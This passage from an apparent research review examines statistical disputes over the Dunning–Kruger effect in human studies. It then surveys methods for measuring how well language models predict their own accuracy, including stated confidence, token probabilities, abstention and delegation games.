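Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grades on an exam four weeks in advance, on a scale from 0 to 10. Anyone who came within 0.25 points entered a draw for a €20 voucher. On average, the 67 students with complete data predicted 7.07 and got 6.45. As the instrument, Feld and colleagues used each student's first-year grade average, which for most came from eight courses. At least eight months separated those grades from the exam, so an illness or a lucky guess was unlikely to affect both.

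The ordinary slope of overestimation on the exam grade was −0.77. The corrected slope was −0.60, and the difference was statistically significant. Predictions therefore rose by about 0.4 grade points for each point of skill. Together the two slopes imply a reliability of about 0.58 for the exam, which is a lot of luck, yet luck accounts for less than a quarter of the original slope. This is what the slope formula leads us to expect, because the artifact is small when self-assessments track ability weakly. On the corrected line, a student near the bottom of the class, at the 10th percentile of skill, was overconfident by about 1.8 grade points, and one at the 90th percentile was underconfident by 0.2. (The paper's text gives 1.41 for the weaker student, which does not follow from its own coefficients.)

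The students knew their grade averages, and a lucky first year may have made some of them too optimistic about the exam. Feld and colleagues point out that this would pull the corrected slope towards zero, so the true slope could be steeper. The first-year average used as the instrument reflects general academic skill, whereas the exam also required skills specific to the course. The corrected slope therefore describes how predictions change with the skill common to both, which students may have judged better than the rest because they had eight grades to judge it by.

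The exam scores in Ehrlinger and colleagues' study also imply a corrected slope of about −0.6. Researchers disagree about how to interpret a slope that remains after correction. Replication Index quotes Dunning's 2011 argument that calling the pattern regression merely relabels it, since one still has to explain why people's estimates follow their results so loosely. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, answer that imperfect correlation produces regression even between height and weight, which we can measure precisely. They argue that a regressive relationship is not evidence that the poorest performers especially lack insight. They are right that the slope cannot show this, because b would be the same even if weak performers' estimates scattered twice as widely around the same line as strong performers' did.

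### Allowing for randomness in the predictions as well

Most studies of people have only one score for each person. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, tried to correct for luck in another way and concluded that the most able people are the most overconfident. Their paper mainly presents a theory of how overconfidence evolved, which treats self-belief as a costly signal, like a peacock's tail. A near-expert driver with extreme confidence is less likely to crash than a novice with the same confidence, so able people risk less by thinking highly of themselves. The theory therefore predicts that overconfidence rises with ability, or b > 1 in our notation.

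Dawson and de Meza reanalyzed one of the largest modern replications of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, which had several thousand participants. They explain in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* that grouping people by the score they expected, instead of the score they got, removes the distortion from luck on the test, and that they then built on this to treat the randomness in scores and in predictions equally. People with high expectations did better on the test and were also more overconfident. The University of Bath, where Dawson works, announced the result as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger claim.

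Grouping people by expectation could not establish this alone, because it introduces the opposite distortion. Random error in the expectations makes the most confident people look overconfident. Treating the two kinds of randomness equally should balance the distortions, but only if the two kinds are about equally large.

One score and one self-assessment per person are not enough to show whether the least able people are the most overconfident. A researcher can compute the variance of the scores, the variance of the self-assessments and their covariance, but there are four unknowns: the slope b of self-assessment on ability, the spread of ability, the amount of luck in the scores and the amount of noise in the self-assessments. The researcher therefore has to add an assumption, and the answer can depend entirely on which one. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, self-assessments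 have a standard deviation of 18, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If luck and noise have the same variance, b is 1.43 and the most able people are the most overconfident. If the test instead has a reliability of 0.8, the same data give a b of 0.75, and the least able people are the most overconfident.

If luck and noise are equal, b can exceed 1 only where self-assessments vary more than scores do. If there is more noise than luck, the variance of the self-assessments must exceed that of the scores by more than the difference between noise and luck. There could easily be more noise than luck, since adding questions to a test reduces the luck in its score but not the noise in a single guess. The reversal also requires luck and noise to be unrelated, which is doubtful in Kruger and Dunning's design, because participants estimate their scores after the test and may know about some of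 their luck.

Feld and colleagues' students don't fit the reversal. The standard deviation was 0.86 for their predictions and 2.01 for their grades. Even if all the randomness lay in the grades and none in the predictions, b would be about 0.79, still below 1, though with 67 students that figure is rough. Dawson and de Meza's participants may have differed from these students. No published reply to Dawson and de Meza's result seems to have appeared by December 2026. A second test score for the same participants would settle much of the matter, because using it as an instrument recovers b however noisy the self-assessments are.

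### Getting a second score from a language model

A second score is easy to get for a language model. Researchers can test the model any number of times, and if each test starts in a fresh conversation, nothing carries over from the one before. But running the same questions again does not give the kind of second score the correction needs.

Luck in a model's score has two sources. The model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and the test questions may suit it better or worse than the subject as a whole. A rerun changes only the first, so luck in the choice of questions appears in both P1 and P2 and is counted as ability. The model with 30 questions per subject that tracks its ability perfectly has an ordinary slope of −0.52. If it answers every question the same way each time, a rerun produces identical scores and the "corrected" slope is still −0.52. If a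 third of the luck comes from variation between runs and the rest from the choice of questions, the corrected slope is −0.42. The corrected slope is zero only if the second test uses a new set of questions.

Rerunning the same questions is enough only when the model reads all 30 and then estimates how many of those it will get right. Chance then affects the score only through variation between runs, because the questions aren't a sample from a larger set. If the model instead estimates how good it is at law, the researcher needs different law questions. Related questions, such as several about one passage, should go into the same half, since a model that misreads the passage will lose points on all of them.

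Splitting the test does not remove errors that affect both halves alike. Suppose a grading program rejects correct chemistry answers because of how the model writes its formulas. The model loses points on both halves of the chemistry test, and an accurate self-assessment looks too high. If such grading errors shift subject scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, unrelated to ability, the model that tracks its ability perfectly gets a corrected slope of −0.20, and adding questions will not help. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect when they are more common in some subjects than in others. Grading the second half by a different method would help if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. This problem matters most in comparisons of many models on a large benchmark, where luck is too small to need correcting but a grader that mishandles some models' answers can still change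 the slope.

Self-assessments made after a test need one more precaution. Feld and colleagues show that the instrument still works for them, even if people know part of their luck, as long as the luck in the second score is unrelated to the luck in the first. A researcher can break this condition by splitting the test only after the model has assessed itself on all of it, because the self-assessment then contains some of the luck from both halves, including P2. If the perfectly tracking model with 30 questions per subject picks up half of its luck, the corrected slope comes out at about +0.55, and the model seems to grow more overconfident as its ability rises. The same thing happens if the self-assessment is the model's average confidence over all the questions in a subject, because that average falls when the questions happen to be hard. To prevent this, the researcher should take the self-assessment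 from the first half alone and compute P2 from questions the model had not seen when it gave its estimate.

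## Testing whether weak performers judge themselves worse

A corrected slope averages over all performers, but the metacognitive-deficit account is about the weak ones. If weak performers are worse at judging themselves, their self-assessments should either scatter more widely than those of strong performers or respond less to differences in ability. If they respond less, a curve of self-assessment against ability would be nearly flat at low ability and steeper at high ability. In 2020 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed a test for each pattern in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*.

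### Unequal scatter and a bent line

The Glejser test checks whether the scatter in self-assessments changes with score. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts self-assessments from scores, measures how far each self-assessment lies above or below the line, and correlates these distances with the scores. A negative correlation means that weak performers' self-assessments scatter more. For example, three people who score 30% might estimate 40%, 60% and 80%, while three who score 80% estimate 65%, 70% and 75%. The line passes through the group averages of 60% and 70%, and the average distance from it is 13 points among the weak performers and 3 among the strong.

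The test uses each estimate's distance from the line, not from the truth, so neither the tilt of the line nor a shared optimism affects it. But as Lebuda and colleagues note, it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If all three weak performers had estimated 60%, each would have been 30 points too high, but the test would have found no scatter among them.

Quadratic regression looks for a bend by adding a squared term to the equation for self-assessments:

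S = a + bT + cT² + u

If T is ability measured from its average, self-assessment rises by b + 2cT points for each point of ability, so a positive c means that it rises faster among strong performers. Researchers substitute the test score for T and check whether the squared term explains significantly more of the variance in self-assessments. Luck of equal size at every level of ability changes the slope but doesn't create a curve. It does make a real curve harder to detect. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the measured c is r² times the true one, where r is the test's reliability. On a test with a reliability of 0.48, the measured c would be less than a quarter of its true size.

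Some versions of the metacognitive-deficit account are consistent with a straight line and even scatter. If people overestimated themselves by an extra half point for each point of skill they lacked, the line would be shallower but still straight, and neither test would detect the effect.

### The dispute over rescaled self-ratings

Gignac and Zajenkowski applied the tests to 929 people, who each marked one of 25 boxes to rate their intelligence against other people's and then took an intelligence test. The Glejser correlation was −0.05, and the relation between self-rated and measured intelligence was linear. On this evidence, people of low intelligence judged themselves no less precisely than anyone else.

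Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they converted the boxes into IQ points. They assigned the 25 boxes scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps of five points, but IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who marks box 20 probably means that they are more intelligent than about 80% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded 135, a level that about one person in a hundred reaches.

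| Box marked | Gignac and Zajenkowski's IQ value | Hiller's IQ value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 69 |
| 5 | 60 | 86 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 25 | 160 | 131 |

Hiller argued that the equal steps made weak performers' errors look too small and strong performers' errors too large, which would hide a Dunning–Kruger effect. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that Gignac and Zajenkowski's most intelligent participants overestimated themselves, whereas top performers in most studies underestimate themselves.

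Hiller's worked examples compare the converted self-rating with the person's measured IQ. The two tests instead use distance from a fitted line, so converting boxes to IQ points in equal steps only changes the units and can't alter either result. The objection matters only if people see the steps between boxes as unequal. Hiller believes they do, because he thinks people treat the boxes as percentiles, but he acknowledges that he hasn't tested this.

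Gignac and Zajenkowski (2023) replied in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*. They reanalysed the data with Hiller's conversion and again found no evidence for the effect. They also found one study that had asked people for their percentile in intelligence, as Hiller recommended. Its results largely failed to support the effect under nonlinear regression.

The reply does not refute Hiller's general point that whether a line bends depends on the scale. Nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale of "financial knowledge" is as large as the step from 6 to 7. He recommends asking people for a percentile or an estimated score, or showing them the bell curve of IQ scores and letting them place themselves on it.

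### Replications in other samples

*Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) had already used the bell-curve format with 281 people, mostly university students. Its quartile charts showed the Dunning–Kruger pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. The Glejser test showed more scatter among weak performers only for verbal intelligence, with a correlation of −0.17. The curve for numerical intelligence seemed to bend, but the bend was no longer statistically significant once Hofer and colleagues excluded one participant.

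In two studies of creativity, Lebuda and colleagues asked 425 and 317 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. Participants rated themselves before and after the task, in general and in comparison with others. The quartile charts showed the pattern in all eight analyses. The Glejser correlations were all negative but small, between −0.05 and −0.13, and four were significant. Only one curve bent significantly, and the second study did not replicate it. Lebuda and colleagues calculate that detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes more than 780 people. Weak performers may therefore judge themselves slightly less precisely, by an amount that studies of this size would usually miss.

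Studies with larger samples have found evidence of a bend. Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden used survey data representative of the United States in *Reevaluating the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) and reported a small effect. Their measure of self-assessed intelligence combined two questions, one with six possible answers and one with four, so Hiller's concern about unequal steps also applies.

*Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) used better measures, taken from a study of people born in Britain in a single week of 1970. It combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability for 4,429 of them. Its measure of self-assessment combined seven questions asked at ages 10 and 16, such as whether "I am clever" applied to the child. With both measures in standard deviations, b was 0.553 and c was 0.119, so self-assessment rose by 0.32 per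 unit of ability among children one standard deviation below average and by 0.79 among those one standard deviation above. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than equally able boys, but the two curves bent to a similar degree, so a group's overall confidence is separate from the bend in its curve.

Adamecz and colleagues describe the squared term as a 10% improvement and compare it with the 1.1% that Dunkel and colleagues found. The 10% is a relative gain, from 25.0% of the variance explained to 27.6%. It is probably fairer to compare the 1.1% with the increase of 2.6 percentage points, since researchers usually report such gains as a share of total variance. That increase is still more than twice Dunkel and colleagues' figure, and a measure of ability based on 18 tests is less affected by luck, which can hide a curve in the relationship.

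The bend in the British data also depends heavily on the scale. When Adamecz and colleagues converted both measures to percentiles, the bend remained, but the relative improvement fell from 10% to about 2%. The self-assessment questions may also contribute to the bend, because they allowed only two or three meaningful answers each. If they distinguish poorly between children with a low opinion of their ability and children with a very low one, the curve will flatten at the bottom regardless of how well the children judge themselves.

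### A rational person with a prior

Any bend is small, so most of the Dunning–Kruger pattern needs another explanation. People may be reasoning sensibly from what they believed about themselves before the test. Suppose everyone expects to have an ability of 65%, then moves their estimate halfway towards their score after the test. This is sound Bayesian reasoning if the earlier belief rests on as much evidence as the test provides. The middle column of the table gives the resulting estimates. The last column assumes that weaker performers learn less from the test. They move 38% of the way after a score of 20%, and the share rises steadily to 70% after a perfect score.

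| Score | Estimate if everyone moves halfway | Estimate if weaker performers move less |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| 40% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 89.5% |

The Dunning–Kruger pattern appears even in the middle column, where all performers treat the evidence in the same way. The weakest overestimate themselves by 22.5 points and the strongest underestimate themselves by 17.5. A deficit adds a bend to this pattern, but the two columns differ by less than 2 points for scores between 40% and 80%, and only very weak and very strong performers show much of a difference.

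Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, worked this idea out in full and tested it. Their simulated person begins with a prior, a bell curve of beliefs about their own ability θ, with mean μ. On a question of difficulty β with five options, the probability of answering correctly is

q = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

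where 0.2 is the chance of guessing right. The person also judges whether each answer was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. The probability that an answer seems right is therefore

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

The person estimates θ by combining the prior with their sense of which answers were right or wrong, allowing for uncertainty about how hard the questions were. Jansen and colleagues then convert this estimate into an expected score.

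The error rate ε determines how much the person can learn from the test. If ε is 0.5, the probability above is 0.5 at every level of ability, so the answers carry no information and the estimate stays at the prior. If ε is 0.4, someone who guesses every answer should feel right about 44% of the time, and someone who gets everything right should feel right 60% of the time. These figures are close, so a sensible person would move only a little from the prior.

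In simulations with ε set to zero and a prior centred on average ability, low scorers overestimated themselves and the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves. A more optimistic prior raised the estimates, which increased low scorers' errors, and a higher ε flattened the line relating estimates to scores. The zero-error case is artificial, because someone who knew exactly which answers were right could count them, whereas the simulated person reports an inferred ability. Participants in the experiments had to say how many questions they had got right, so a prior can affect their estimates only because they are unsure about their answers.

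### An error rate that depends on skill

To represent the metacognitive-deficit account, Jansen and colleagues let the error rate fall as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

They compared this version with one in which everybody has the same error rate. For each of two studies, they recruited about 4,000 people online, who answered 20 questions on grammar or logical reasoning and then estimated their score. The questions followed Kruger and Dunning's originals as closely as possible.

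The table shows how well the two versions fitted. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better. The typical miss is the root-mean-square difference between the model's predictions and participants' estimates, calculated from the sums of squared errors in the paper.

| | Grammar | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
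| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Mean score, of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Mean estimate, of 20 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Error rate if the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Error rate if it depends on skill, from a zero to a perfect score | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| BIC, same error rate | 19,303 | 19,847 |
| BIC, skill-dependent error rate | 19,274 | 19,798 |
| Typical miss, same error rate | 3.76 questions | 3.97 questions |
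| Typical miss, skill-dependent error rate | 3.74 questions | 3.94 questions |

The BIC differences of 29 and 49 are strong evidence for the skill-dependent version, since researchers usually treat a difference of 10 as decisive. But that version predicts a participant's estimate better by only 0.02 or 0.03 questions out of 20. The evidence is strong despite this small improvement because a sample of 3,500 people makes even a very slight bend easy to detect.

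It is less clear that the bend reflects trouble recognising errors. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from a single estimate at the end of the test and didn't ask participants about individual answers. They acknowledge that changing the width of the prior has similar effects to changing ε. Weak performers who recognise their mistakes well but hold a firmer opinion of their ability would therefore produce much the same curve. McIntosh and colleagues' 2022 experiment, which measured confidence in each answer, found no deficit in metacognitive efficiency among poor performers.

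Luck could also explain the pattern at the bottom of the scale. On a 20-question test with five options per question, people who guess every answer average 4 correct, and whether one of them gets 2 or 6 is chance. Their estimates of their own scores should be about the same in either case, so the curve flattens there. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, compared a straight line with a flexible curve in what appear to be the same data, two samples of about 3,500 people each who took grammar and logic tests. The extra overestimation was at most 7 to 9 percentile points and affected only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people in each sample, all of whom had scored at chance level. Gignac also found that reliability fell to about 0.40 at the extremes, which makes even this small effect hard to interpret.

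### Dunning's exchange with McIntosh and Della Sala

Dunning has cited Jansen and colleagues' result in defence of the original account. In March 2022 McIntosh and Della Sala argued in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that statistical artifacts shape the Dunning–Kruger pattern so strongly that it offers no real evidence for a deficit. Dunning replied in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022) that the pattern had survived attempts to remove the artifacts. He acknowledged that it was somewhat smaller in Feld and colleagues' study, which avoided double-dipping, but stressed that it remained. He added that people's misjudgments are real and can have consequences, whatever causes them.

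McIntosh and Della Sala agreed that the pattern is strong and that double-dipping doesn't explain all of it. They also accepted that people can be overconfident for psychological reasons when they apply a wrong rule and believe it is right. In Dunning's example, people work out how much £100 grows to in 20 years at 5% compound interest. Those who think money grows in a straight line answer £200 with great confidence, but the correct answer is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala also expected that good measurements would often find the poorest performers least able to tell their successes from their failures. They denied only that this would make such people overconfident or deluded.

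The remaining dispute is partly about words. McIntosh and Della Sala use "Dunning–Kruger effect" for the pattern, and complain that Dunning uses it sometimes for the pattern and sometimes for his explanation of it. More substantively, they disagree about how much of the pattern a deficit explains. Dunning takes the better fit of Jansen and colleagues' version as confirmation of his account, while McIntosh and Della Sala point out that it fits only slightly better and that the two versions look identical in a quartile chart. Quartile averages would hide a bend anyway, because they mix extreme scores with more ordinary ones. But the tiny improvement in predicting individual estimates supports McIntosh and Della Sala's view that the deficit, if there is one, accounts for little of the pattern.

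Dunning also cited evidence that doesn't involve a chart. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the test, and only three of those knew it before they saw a video of their performance. But that number would also be low if every student, good or bad, had assumed they had passed. After the video, 17 of the 36 recognised that they had failed. At least 14 students therefore knew enough to see their mistakes once they could watch themselves, so a lack of skill can't have hidden the failure from them.

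McIntosh and Della Sala objected that some of Dunning's other examples measure the same thing twice. In a survey on vaccines, people who endorsed myths about autism knew least about autism, which is nearly a tautology if the knowledge test included those myths. Dunning kept his view in a later interview, Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, saying that critics concentrate on the first two studies of the 1999 paper and overlook the 25 years of research since.

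### Using the tests on language models

A researcher could apply these tests to many models on one benchmark, or to one model's results in many subjects. Either way, the number of models or subjects needed depends on how far their accuracies extend towards the extremes. If self-assessments scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 215 subjects spread evenly between accuracies of 20% and 100% are enough to detect the bend in the last column of the table of estimates above with 80% probability. If the accuracies run only from 40% to 80%, the researcher needs about 3,400. Jansen and colleagues found a similar pattern for people in preliminary simulations. Even with 4,000 participants, who mostly had middling scores, about one simulated study in six failed to favour the skill-dependent version.

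Six models are too few to detect an effect as small as those in the human studies. With six cases, a Glejser correlation must exceed 0.81 in size to be significant, and the largest one Hofer and colleagues found was −0.17. A curve with a squared term can fit any three points exactly, so only three of the six models are left to test its fit. A single model trained to sound modest could create or remove the bend. Models from the same family also share much of their training, so six models from two families provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

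The self-assessments should be on a scale with equal steps. This is easier with language models than it was in studies of intelligence, because a researcher can ask how many of 100 questions the model expects to get right and compare the answer with its actual score. Labels such as "fairly confident" would bring back Hiller's problem. The scale also shouldn't end too early. For example, when a model chooses one of four options, its confidence in that option can't fall below 25%, and this floor flattens the curve among the weakest subjects, which looks like a deficit.

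Luck can also distort the Glejser test, because it affects scores near 50% more than scores near 90%. Suppose a model's self-assessments equal its true ability in every subject, and its ability averages 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If it answers 30 questions per subject, its self-assessments will have a standard deviation of about 8 points among subjects where it got 15 right, but under 6 points among those where it got 27 right. The Glejser correlation would then tend to be negative even though the model's self-assessments are perfectly accurate. A researcher can allow for this by simulating such a model and comparing the real correlation with the simulated one instead of with zero.

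A researcher with only a few models learns more by collecting a confidence judgment on each of several thousand questions. Each model then provides enough data to measure its discrimination, so the researcher can compare a weak model with a strong one directly.

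## Asking a model how well it will do

A confidence judgment can be a number the model writes, a probability the researcher reads from its output, or a decision such as whether to answer or pass. Liu and colleagues suspect that published evaluations disagree partly because they measure confidence in different ways.

### The methods of 2022

Much of today's practice goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its next token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.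 P(True) also improved when the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them, though the gain was smaller for code and long mathematical solutions. The model can probably use disagreement among the five answers to gauge its uncertainty.

For P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems. Training on several kinds of task, still without mathematics problems of this type, raised the AUROC on those problems to 0.752. The researchers also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside.

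Asking the model to state a percentage has since become the usual method. Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, and training a model as a chat assistant can distort them. Models also now follow instructions well enough to give a percentage without being shown examples.

### Forms of answer

| Form | Sample prompt or procedure | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | "How likely are you to answer this question correctly? Reply with a number from 0 to 100." | The number |
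| Token probability | "Proposed answer: 1947. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | The probability of "A" |
| Agreement | Ask the question 20 times in fresh conversations | The share of replies that give the most common answer |
| Comparison | "Which of these two questions are you more likely to get right?" | The question the model picks |
| Choice | "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and passing 0.6." | Whether the model answers or passes |

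A researcher can ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage, before or after the attempt, and compare the answer directly with a success rate. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls such explicit reports the true test of a model's metacognitive confidence, because with the other methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. Explicit reports are therefore a good choice for testing whether a model can tell a user how sure it is. Someone who only wants to predict failures can use whichever signal predicts them best.

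Token probabilities are much finer-grained than stated percentages, but as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out, the probability of a written answer partly measures fluency. A correct answer can have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Lettered options and P(True) avoid this by reducing the answer to one token. The probabilities usually still need to be calibrated by rescaling them, using a separate set of questions with known answers.

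Agreement among a model's sampled answers to the same question can indicate its confidence without a self-report or access to probabilities. This method requires many runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. It is also unsuitable for estimating performance in advance, because the model has to attempt the question repeatedly first.

Asking a model which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly avoids a numerical scale, and so avoids any tendency to reply "95". Researchers have used such comparisons to rank tasks by the confidence of code models. Comparisons give only an order, so they can't reveal overconfidence. Presenting each pair in both orders is also sensible, in case the model tends to pick whichever question comes first.

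Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, had 15 models sort groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Of two questions, the harder was the one the model got wrong or, if it got both right or both wrong, the one on which it used more tokens. The larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning models did no better than others (68.3% against 68.7%). They answered 88% of the questions correctly, so nearly four pairs out of five probably had the same outcome and were ranked by token count, which means the test mostly measured whether models could predict how much they would write.

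### Choices in place of reports

In the sample prompt that offers a choice between answering and passing, a model maximizing its expected score should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 60%. A researcher can estimate the model's confidence without asking for it by varying the value of passing and finding where the model switches between the two. This assumes that the model chooses only to maximize points, but a model trained to be helpful may answer even when passing has the higher expected score.

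Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options, then gave them the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round, after rescaling, predicted which questions it would abstain on in the second much better than the questions' general difficulty or wording did. The researchers also asked for a verbal confidence rating in a separate request. This rating separated right from wrong answers less well than the token probabilities did, but adding it improved the prediction of when the model would abstain, so the two measures don't capture exactly the same thing.

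GPT-4o used its confidence rather inefficiently. It passed on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so if confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of roughly 94%. The prompt may partly explain this, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o may have passed on questions that looked like traps as well as those it found hard.

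To test whether confidence causes the choice, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing them towards a high-confidence pattern reduced passing to 7.0%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 66.5%. They derived the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over passing with questions where the two were close, so the pattern may reflect how inclined Gemma was to pass, as well as its confidence.

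Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests models by their choices instead of their self-reports, because models have read so much human writing about self-knowledge that they can produce convincing reports without having any self-knowledge. His tests borrow from research on animals, which can't report at all. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then tries to maximise the team's score by either answering each new question itself or leaving it to the teammate. A model that knows its limits should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

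Ackerman compared these decisions with the models' results on an earlier test of the same questions, controlling for visible features such as topic and length. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the relation was weak. The largest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The largest partial correlation between delegation and the uncertainty in token probabilities was nearly 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was ever more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two question sets.

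The game itself, rather than a lack of self-knowledge, may explain some of this weakness. OpenAI's models nearly always kept too many questions, whatever the teammate's record. Models also changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so the earlier result only imperfectly predicted what they would have got right during the game.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gave the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, without showing it that answer. In the control, he told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, though at best about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of the other strategies he tested,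 such as guessing at random, could explain the result on either multiple-choice set.

Models' choices also depend on the stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the prompt described one answer as risky, all three models shifted their decisions in the appropriate direction. This is sensible, but it means that how often a model passes on a question doesn't measure its confidence unless the prompt fixes the penalty for a mistake.

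### Before or after the attempt

A reasoning model asked to predict how well it will do on a short task can solve the task in its hidden reasoning before it gives the estimate. Experimenters can prevent this by switching the reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did, or by limiting the reply to one token. Ackerman found that models could still succeed at the Delegate Game when they output only the decision to answer or delegate. Merely instructing the model to reply briefly is less reliable. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's model wrote at length even though the prompt asked for a single number.

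Researchers can check whether a model's estimates depend on first finding the answers by having it answer the same questions under the restrictions that apply to its estimates. If it solves 5% of the mathematics problems without reasoning and 80% with reasoning, the estimates it makes without reasoning can't depend much on having found the answers. Estimating and answering can hardly be separated for factual questions, because a model may recall the answer in the single step that produces its estimate.

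*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of estimate on science questions from high-school to expert level. In one condition, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it read the ten questions, estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in a separate request. The table shows the average calibration error (the typical gap, in percentage points, between estimates and success rates), recalculated from the results for the nine combinations of subject and level.

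| Model | Estimate after answering | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(The paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The 58.4% improvement over a simple confidence prompt that it reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's, and GPT-4o's was 43%.)

Estimating without answering mainly made the models less confident. This helped on hard questions, where they had been far too confident, but not on easy ones. In college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, the error in its estimates rose from 7.9 to 17.1 points. Only GPT-4o's estimates also followed question difficulty more closely. These results are compatible with *Beyond Calibration*, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 told its right and wrong mathematical answers apart much better after solving the problems. Attempting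 the questions can give a model evidence about which of its answers are wrong and still leave its average estimate too high.

Another weakness of estimates made after a task is that models may not correct their earlier overconfidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and models predicted football games and Academy Awards and played a picture-guessing game. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people appeared to adjust when they estimated their results afterwards. A person who had expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically revise the estimate to about 16.

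*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an early version of the research, shows that the overconfidence was not universal. On football predictions, ChatGPT was well calibrated on average and people were slightly underconfident, though neither could tell their good predictions from their bad ones very well. Making a football prediction also teaches the predictor little about whether it will come true, so a failure to adjust confidence afterward is more informative in the picture game, where players can notice when no answer comes to mind. Liu and colleagues add that such experiments often use fewer than 50 items, too few for firm conclusions about models in general.

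### Questions, tasks and the model's own behaviour

A researcher can also ask a model how good it is at a whole task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, did this for 31 datasets, with tasks such as predicting diabetes from a patient's records. Four models read a description of each task and predicted their own AUROC on it. In the diabetes task, AUROC measures how well a model separates patients with diabetes from those without. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 1. These self-ratings had some relation to the results for GPT-4o, but little or none for GPT-4o mini and two small open models.

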